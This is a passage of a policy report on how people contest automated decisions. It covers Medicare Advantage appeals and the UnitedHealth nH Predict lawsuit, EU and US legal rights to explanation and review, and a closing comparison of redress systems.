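A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can usually appeal, whereas Robert Dillon could not appeal against a facial recognition match before police arrested him. The fullest figures on how often patients appeal and win come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, which is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicare Advantage had about 33 million enrollees in 2024. Its insurers decide requests using a mix of written criteria, software and human reviewers, and they do not have to publish how many denials involved an algorithm. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, centers on one tool, nH Predict.

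### Permission before treatment

Under prior authorization, a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer may refuse to pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Medicare pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money whenever it refuses care, whether or not the care was necessary.

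Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to answer an ordinary request, down from 14, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* adds that they must now give specific reasons for a denial. A patient who disagrees can appeal through up to five stages.

| Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|
| The insurer | The patient has 65 days from the date of the notice to appeal; the insurer has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent |
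| An independent reviewer that Medicare hires | The insurer must forward the case if it upholds any part of its denial; the reviewer has the same time to decide |
| An administrative law judge | The patient has 60 days to appeal |
| The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days |
| A federal court | 60 days |

The judge and the federal court hear only cases above a minimum value.

A faster appeal process applies when an insurer wants to stop paying for a nursing facility stay that has already begun. The insurer must give the patient notice at least two days before payment ends. The patient then has until noon on the day before the end date to appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews medical decisions. The organization normally decides within a day of receiving the records it needs. A patient who stays and loses the appeal has to pay for the extra days. Many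 people in Michigan missed a 30-day deadline to appeal, and a patient recovering from a stroke may find a two-day deadline much harder to meet.

### Few appeals, many reversals

KFF's yearly figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers. They count a partial approval as a denial and a partial reversal as a successful appeal.

| Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
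| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | more than 80% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, or about 11%, and won about 380,000 of the appeals, at least in part. They left the other 3.6 million denials unchallenged. The appeal rate has risen by about half since 2019, when it was 7.5%, while the success rate has stayed above 80% throughout.

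The newest figures, for 2025, look quite different. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Much of the difference could come from the method, since KFF averaged percentages that six large insurers posted on their websites, weighting them by enrollment, whereas the earlier figures came from counts of every request. The 67% figure may also include later stages of appeal. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the appeal rate for 2025 is unknown.

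Insurers with very different denial rates can deny about the same number of requests per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share of any large insurer, and Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

### Why most denials can still be correct

An April 2022 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the watchdog for the federal health department, suggests that far fewer than four out of five denials are wrong, even if four out of five appeals succeed. The auditors reviewed a random sample of denials rather than relying on appeals. They selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019 and used 247 of them, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under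 Medicare Advantage*. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases.

The auditors found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 17%. If every week of 2019 was similar, these insurers wrongly denied nearly 85,000 requests that year, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*. Some insurers had applied criteria that are not in Medicare's rules. Others had asked for more documents when the file already justified the treatment. Staff and computer systems also made plain mistakes.

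The audit is consistent with the appeal figures if people who were wrongly denied are much more likely to appeal than people who were correctly denied. Suppose insurers deny 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongly. At the 2019 appeal rate, 75 of the denials are appealed, and about 60 of those appeals succeed. For simplicity, the table assumes that every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and that every failed appeal challenges a correct one.

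| | Wrongly denied | Correctly denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Appealed and upheld | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Not appealed | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

In this example, 80% of appeals succeed although 87% of the denials are correct. Patients and doctors appeal nearly half of the wrong denials but fewer than 2% of the correct ones. Such a gap is plausible because doctors have more reason to spend an hour on an appeal when they know that the records support the treatment than when they were only hoping for approval. Still, more than half of the wrong denials stand because nobody appeals them.

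The table simplifies real appeals. Some succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it. If many of the 60 reversals are of this kind, appeals correct even fewer of the 130 wrong denials. The audit also examined only denials, so it could not show how often insurers approved care that they should have refused.

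The rules for appeals affect the success rate too. Insurers running Medicaid plans reversed 47% of appealed denials in 2025, and those on the federal insurance marketplace reversed 43%. Neither system automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at first appeals.

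The type of care makes an even larger difference. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people who can leave the hospital but are not ready to go home. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). MedCity News (2026) reports that appeals succeeded 43% of the time for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% of the time for long-term care hospitals. Insurers may find denials of these two types of care easier to defend because they can argue that a cheaper nursing facility would be enough.

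The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the 95% figure "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The concern is reasonable, but only a random sample of those denials could show how many were wrong.

### An estimate of the day a patient can leave

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates what care the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when the patient should go home.

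An estimate based on similar patients can be accurate on average but wrong for someone who recovers slowly for a reason the inputs don't capture. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he spent about a month in a nursing facility without physical activity while the bones healed, which weakened his muscles before therapy could begin. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 and stopped on July 20, telling him that more days there were "not medically necessary". His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement. He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal by letter around August 1. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a commentary by a critic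 of the insurance industry.

The estates of Lokken and another patient sued in November 2023, and more patients and families joined later. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override patients' doctors. They also say the company told employees to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and disciplined or fired those who did not. If that is true, human reviewers had little freedom to correct the tool's estimates.

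UnitedHealth denies all of this. It told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that it bases them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

Both complaints open with the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of denials on appeal, and treat that as the rate at which the tool is wrong. They did not test the tool's estimates against how long patients actually needed care. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the figure in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and adds that it seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other insurers' plans.

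Even if the reversal figure is right, it covers only the denials that people appealed. Lokken lost his appeal, so by this measure his denial would count as correct.

In their complaints, the plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, citing a KFF study of the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, which are separate from Medicare Advantage. Members of Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, more than 50 times that rate. The rate for patients whose insurer ends a stay early could differ from both. If both of the plaintiffs' figures were correct, fewer than one denial in 500 would have been overturned on appeal, and the appeals would not show how many of the rest were wrong.

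A US Senate investigation provides better evidence for the plaintiffs. It found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care people receive after a hospital stay, more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the new arrangement led to more denials, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software and how much from a stricter policy. UnitedHealth also denies many requests in settings where it says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. In June 2024, it denied 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66% of those for inpatient rehabilitation.

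### What is left of the lawsuit

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* lists unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair competition among the claims the plaintiffs brought. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and these two claims could proceed because a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without having to interpret Medicare law.

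Tunheim also let the plaintiffs sue even though none of them had completed every stage of appeal. Snowbeck, in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, quotes his finding that they had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile. Appeals that take months do little to help patients who need therapy right away.

The surviving claims depend mainly on whether a person or the software made the coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving how often nH Predict is wrong, or lose even if its estimates are poor.

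In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a large amount of internal material (*Order*, 2026). Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins divided the plaintiffs' requests as follows.

| UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
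| Nursing-facility policies and staff training materials since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |
| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Figures on the company's overall value and profits |
| Government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
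| Records and members of the internal board that reviews its AI | |

This material could show whether managers punished employees for departing from the estimates. It will be much less useful for measuring the tool's accuracy, because an expert cannot rerun a patient's case without the data and rules. Houston's teachers also lacked the data and rules they needed to check their scores, but their constitutional claim directly challenged that secrecy, which Lokken's contract claims do not.

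The case is still far from a verdict. On September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The defense matters because the plaintiffs want damages for everyone who, in their view, overpaid for a plan that did not provide the promised review. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking to represent a class of members and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, Elkins told both sides to propose new dates, so these may be delayed.

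### Rules for insurers' algorithms

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, allows insurers to use algorithms but limits how far they can rely on them. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those exist, which addresses one of the main causes of wrong denials in the 2022 audit. CMS guidance from February 2024 requires decisions to reflect the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but it may not stop paying on the predicted date without first checking the patient's current condition. A doctor or another suitable health professional must also review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary.

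These rules are sensible but difficult to enforce from outside, because a patient can get the same letter whether the reviewer read the file carefully or simply accepted the software's date. The 1% target alleged in the Lokken case, if it existed, would be good evidence that reviewers were simply accepting the date, but a patient appealing a denial has no way to find such a target. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Researchers could then at least compare appeals of those denials with appeals of other denials.

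### AI review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for only a few services. It completed about 628,000 reviews in 2024, compared with 53 million in Medicare Advantage. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year trial of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and some procedures for joint and back pain. Private companies use AI to help review requests for these treatments, and a human clinician must approve any refusal. CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save, so they have much the same incentive to refuse care as a Medicare Advantage insurer.

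Appeal results may be a poor measure of WISeR's accuracy. In traditional Medicare's existing program, reviewers denied 27.6% of requests in 2022, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of the denials, and only 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. The success rate is probably low partly because providers can correct a denied request and resubmit it as often as they like, which removes many of the easy cases before anyone appeals. Providers can also resubmit under WISeR, so a low success rate there would not prove that the AI makes few mistakes. CMS would learn more by having doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials, as the inspector general did in 2022.

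### Appeals that AI helps to write

Patients can now also use AI to write their appeals. A general chatbot can draft one from a denial letter and medical records, and services such as Claimable, Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance specialize in this. The software can find the relevant coverage rule, match it to the patient's records and produce a letter in minutes. It can also invent a medical study or misread a record, so the patient or doctor needs to check the draft.

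These tools could plausibly lead to more appeals, since writing one takes time and skill that many sick people lack. National figures cannot yet show whether they have. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2023, but few people used these tools then, and the 2025 figures don't include the number of appeals.

The effect of appeal-drafting services on success is also hard to judge. A company might truthfully advertise that 80% of its customers win, but Medicare Advantage patients who appealed in 2024 won about that often. An 80% success rate would be stronger evidence on the federal marketplace, where 43% of appeals succeeded in 2025, unless the company's customers had stronger cases to begin with. A fair test would offer drafting help to a random half of patients whose insurers had denied their requests, then compare how many in each half appealed and how many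 got their treatment.

The share of wrong denials that appeals correct matters more than the success rate of appeals. In the example of 1,000 denials, suppose that AI help leads to another 100 appeals, 40 of them against wrong denials, and that only those 40 succeed. The success rate falls from 80% to 57%, but appeals now correct 100 of the 130 wrong denials instead of 60.

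## Legal rights to contest an automated decision

A Medicare Advantage patient can appeal a denial because Medicare has its own appeal process. Most people denied a loan, an apartment or a job by software have no similar process. The European Union and a few US states have tried to address this with general rights covering many kinds of decisions. The EU's main right has applied since 2018. Most of the newer rights had little or no practical effect in December 2026, and lawmakers had narrowed or postponed some of them before anyone could use them.

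### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and hiring software that works without human intervention. Lawyers sometimes call Article 22 the Kafka provision, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

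In practice, the right is a ban with three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must also contain safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A welfare claimant assessed under such a law may therefore have weaker rights than a borrower assessed under the contract or consent exception.

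Article 22 covers simple programs as well as machine learning, so it could have applied to fixed-rule software like Michigan's. It does not cover the police, who come under a separate directive, and EU law leaves national security to the member states.

The main weakness of Article 22 of the GDPR is the word "solely" in the phrase "based solely on automated processing". If a clerk looks at a score and clicks "refuse", the organization can argue that a person made the decision. Scholars disagree about whether Article 22 covers decisions that are largely but not entirely automated.

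### When a score is the decision

After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked the credit bureau SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase the data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But a lender cannot explain a score it has bought from someone else.

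In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A credit bureau can therefore owe the applicant the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR even though the lender is the one that refuses the loan. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software. Eightfold's argument that it is only a software company would be a poor defense in Europe if employers routinely rejected the applicants it scored low.

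The ruling does not define how much reliance counts as strong. If a bank overrules the score in one case out of five, its reliance might or might not count as strong, and the applicant would need the bank's records to show how often it overrules the score.

### What a company has to explain

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the system in general or of one person's result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding.

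In February 2025, the Court of Justice largely settled what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer asked how the rating was made, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked its trade secrets. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, quotes the Court's ruling that the company must explain the "procedure and principles" behind the actual result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

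This suggestion is practical but helps only with some errors. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned €300 more a month. If the lender recorded her income wrongly, she can now spot the mistake. If the recorded income is correct, she gains recourse but no way to contest the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues want people to get any evidence that would help them contest a decision, such as whether other models would have decided their case differently. If half of the equally accurate models would have approved a loan applicant, her refusal depended on the lender's choice of model as much as on anything about her. They add that if a decision-maker cannot give people enough support to challenge a decision, it may be questionable whether that decision should be automated at all.

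The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a company's trade secrets were at stake. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. This ruling and the SCHUFA ruling interpret a law already in force, so people can rely on them now.

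### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

Under a 2016 directive, airlines flying into or out of the EU send booking records, including names, itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme, and in June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

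The judges had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the software turned out to be false positives when officers checked them. The Court relied on these checks in upholding the scheme, and required officers to review every match individually before passing it on.

The directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also noted that the way AI works is often opaque, so it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. Without knowing why, the passenger cannot show, for example, that the program discriminated. Using such a system could therefore deprive people of the effective judicial remedy guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

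The ruling is less clear about models that learn from data during development and then stay fixed until someone replaces them, as most models in these settings do. A fixed model does not rewrite its own criteria, so it might satisfy the first part of the reasoning. It could still fail the second if nobody can explain why it flagged someone. An agency would probably be safest with a fixed model whose individual flags an officer can explain, but the Court did not decide that case.

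The ruling also requires that, if a passenger sues, the judge be able to examine the grounds and the evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. When Saad bin Khalid challenged the No Fly List, he never learned even the name of the organization he supposedly associated with. The security exception could produce the same result in Europe, since these searches are partly aimed at terrorism.

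The ruling is binding law in December 2026. It concerns passenger data, but Article 47 applies wherever EU law does, so people can make the same argument about other opaque systems.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people the right to ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated. The organization only has to have decided "on the basis of" the system's output, so the right still applies if an employee gave the final approval. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

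Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the right does not cover critical infrastructure, such as power grids. EU or national law can restrict it further, and it applies only so far as no other EU law already grants the same right. Software that only follows rules written by people generally does not count as AI under the Act, so a system like Michigan's would probably fall outside it.

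Article 86 also gives people a right only to an explanation, not to a review or a correction. BEUC wants the European Commission to issue guidelines connecting Article 86 to Article 85, which lets people complain to the authority that enforces the Act. That authority could act against a lender's unlawful AI system, but this would not reverse the lender's refusal of an applicant's loan.

It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of August 2, 2026 did not change, so on paper the right already applies.

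A bank has at least two arguments that Article 86 does not apply to it. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the bank can say that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption could cover every credit-scoring system now in use, many of them for years. Public authorities, however, have a fixed deadline of August 2030 to comply. The argument against the bank is that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

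The delay also applies to the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved, which starts only in December 2027. Until then, an applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about.

A separate Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 and allowed automated decisions for a contract even where a human could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations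 with the Parliament and the Commission come next. Article 22 stays as it is until those negotiations produce a law.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed one of the first broad US state laws on AI in May 2024. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that the law was due to start in February 2026 and then on June 30. On May 14, 2026, before the law could start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

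Colorado's new law covers consequential decisions that automated tools "materially influence", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). That is much broader than covering only decisions based "solely" on automated tools. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an adverse outcome includes a materially worse price or other term, so a borrower who gets a loan at a much higher interest rate would be covered, as would one who is refused a loan.

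Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists the main duties under the revised law. A business must give notice before it uses the technology and explain its decision in plain language. It must let people correct their data and have a human meaningfully review the result, and it must keep records for three years. In return, the state dropped the 2024 law's requirements for the systems themselves.

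Even the January date is uncertain, because Skadden writes that it depends on the attorney general finishing the required rules in time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is also challenging the law in court. As of June 2026, according to LawFuel, the state could not enforce the law until 14 days after a judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Coloradans may therefore gain these rights in January without anyone enforcing them.

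California's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decisions that took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, lending and health care. They must then give notice in advance, explain the logic and outcome on request, and let people opt out of the automated process. In most cases, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

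The California rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business avoids them only if it has a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This definition deals with token human review better than the word "solely" in Article 22 does. But California's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so the new rules will not help most people who are refused a loan by a bank.

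The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it can influence what states pass. The law firm Skadden thinks Colorado narrowed its law at least partly in response to federal pressure. LawFuel said it was unclear whether the new version would survive a federal challenge.

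### Federal agencies

The Trump administration requires more of its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train the staff who oversee them, and offer remedies or appeals to the people affected. They must stop using systems that do not comply. The memorandum is in force, but a person generally cannot sue to enforce it because it is an instruction to agencies, not a statute. It also does not cover national security systems.

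Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. FedScoop then asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements and others had work left to do, while a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied.

It is too easy for an agency to reclassify an AI tool as not high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, describes the process for hiring tools, some of which the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. An agency can decide that a tool's output is not a principal basis for its decisions and record this in writing for its chief AI officer, who also decides on requests to waive individual requirements. Agencies must publish their waivers and risk determinations with a justification, so outsiders can see the reasons, but they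 cannot easily check whether staff in fact follow the tool's ranking. The same problem made "solely" hard to apply in Europe.

### One refused borrower under each rule

If a lender's software refuses a woman a car loan in the EU, she can also ask for human intervention under a revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. This right applies whenever automated processing played a part in assessing her credit. The lender must explain the assessment, hear her side and, if she asks, review the decision. In the United States, federal credit law requires the lender to give its main reasons for the refusal within 30 days, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit report.

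| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What she learns, and when | Who reviews | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | The logic behind her result, normally within a month of asking | An employee of the lender or credit bureau | Her data and the decision |
| EU consumer credit directive | Yes, through national laws | When refused, that the lender used automation; an explanation on request | An employee of the lender | The assessment and the decision |
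| AI Act, Article 86 | On paper, with doubtful effect | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| Colorado | No, due January 1, 2027 | Notice before use; an explanation after refusal | A human reviewer | Her data and the decision |
| California | Businesses have until January 1, 2027 | Usually nothing from a bank, which is largely exempt | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
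| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, but only if a federal agency is the lender | Whatever the agency's procedure provides | A person at the agency | The decision |
| US federal credit law | Yes | The main reasons, within 30 days | The credit bureau, for errors in her report | Her report, but not the decision |

Her position is strongest in the EU, mostly because of the two rules that are not specific to AI. Neither rule guarantees her a reviewer from outside the company, although Medicare Advantage guarantees patients one. She can take a GDPR breach to a data protection authority or a court and claim compensation for the harm, but those bodies will mostly consider whether the lender respected her rights, not whether she is a good credit risk.

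### Cost, gaming and token review

Businesses object that reviewing decisions by hand removes the savings from automating them. For ordinary lending, the cost of review is modest. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, one applicant in ten contests the refusal and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees. One in ten is close to the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage. AI tools that write appeals might triple the number of appeals, but a lender of that size could probably afford nine reviewers. The objection is more serious for a service that makes millions of small decisions, such as an online platform removing posts.

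Lawmakers have been more willing to reduce the cost of designing and documenting systems. The EU postponed its requirements on testing, data quality and human oversight, saying in its amending regulation that compliance had proved "heavier than expected". Colorado dropped its equivalent requirements but kept the rights people can use after a decision. These changes make systems cheaper to deploy, but catching errors depends more on complaints, which few people make.

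Another objection is that explanations help people game the system. If a lender reveals that holding five credit cards lowers a score, applicants will close two of them without becoming likelier to repay. But telling one person what mattered in her case reveals much less than publishing the model, and many of the facts that matter most, such as payment history, are hard to fake. The objection is stronger for fraud detection, because a fraudster can try again with a different story. California lets businesses withhold information that would undermine their defenses against fraud, and the AI Act excludes financial fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. But people wrongly accused of fraud by software, like the claimants in Michigan, have a particularly urgent need to know why.

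Companies also fear that competitors will copy their models. A rival could learn a good deal from a full formula, but in most cases the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires only an explanation to the individual customer, which would reveal very little. The procedure for disputed secrets is slow, however. In that case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, the Austrian court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

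Human review can be a formality, as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege, but the law can address this. In April 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam heard the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic, and treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22. Uber had to produce evidence of what its reviewers did because it held the records. The drivers would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the review was a sham.

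## Which notice, appeal and correction methods work

The cases so far differ at almost every stage of redress.

| System | Who is told | Who reviews | What the person sees | How long it takes | How often it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorist watchlist | Only citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List, if they complain | The agencies that keep and enforce the list | At most an unclassified summary | About three years for Khalid, from the flight to the final order | 36% of listed US complainants came off or moved to a milder list |
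| UN sanctions list | Everyone on it, because the list is public | An independent Ombudsperson, then the Committee | A summary of the reasons | Nearly 14 months for Dumont | 69% of petitions decided by March 2025 |
| Credit reports | Anyone refused something because of a report | The bureau and the company that supplied the entry | Almost the whole file | 30 to 45 days | About four in five people who filed disputes, with expert help |
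| Michigan fraud findings | Everyone in theory, though many notices went unread | The agency that made the finding | The accusation, but not the wage averaging behind it | Up to four years, until the state finished its review | 70% of penalties that nobody had appealed |
| Police facial recognition | Nobody before the arrest | A judge who hears only the police, then prosecutors | Often nothing about the search | 59 days from arrest to dropped charges for Dillon | Unknown |
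| Medicare Advantage | The patient | The insurer, then an outside reviewer | Specific reasons for the denial | 30 days for a first appeal, or 72 hours if urgent | 81% of appeals in 2024 |
| Automated loan refusal in the EU | The borrower | An employee of the lender | An explanation, on request | About a month for the explanation | Unknown |

The last column cannot rank these systems, because the percentages count different things. Michigan's covers people who never appealed, and Medicare Advantage's covers only those who did. A better measure would be the share of all wrong decisions that a system ends up correcting:

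share corrected = share told × share of those who challenge × share who win × share of wins carried out.

Suppose that an organization notifies 90% of the people its AI system misclassifies, 20% of those notified challenge the decision, 80% of the challengers win, and the organization carries out 90% of the rulings in their favor. It then corrects about 13% of its wrong decisions. Doubling the number of challengers would raise that figure to 26%, while ensuring that every challenger won would raise it only to 16%. In most of these cases, far more people drop out before a hearing than lose at one, although reformers tend to concentrate on the hearing.

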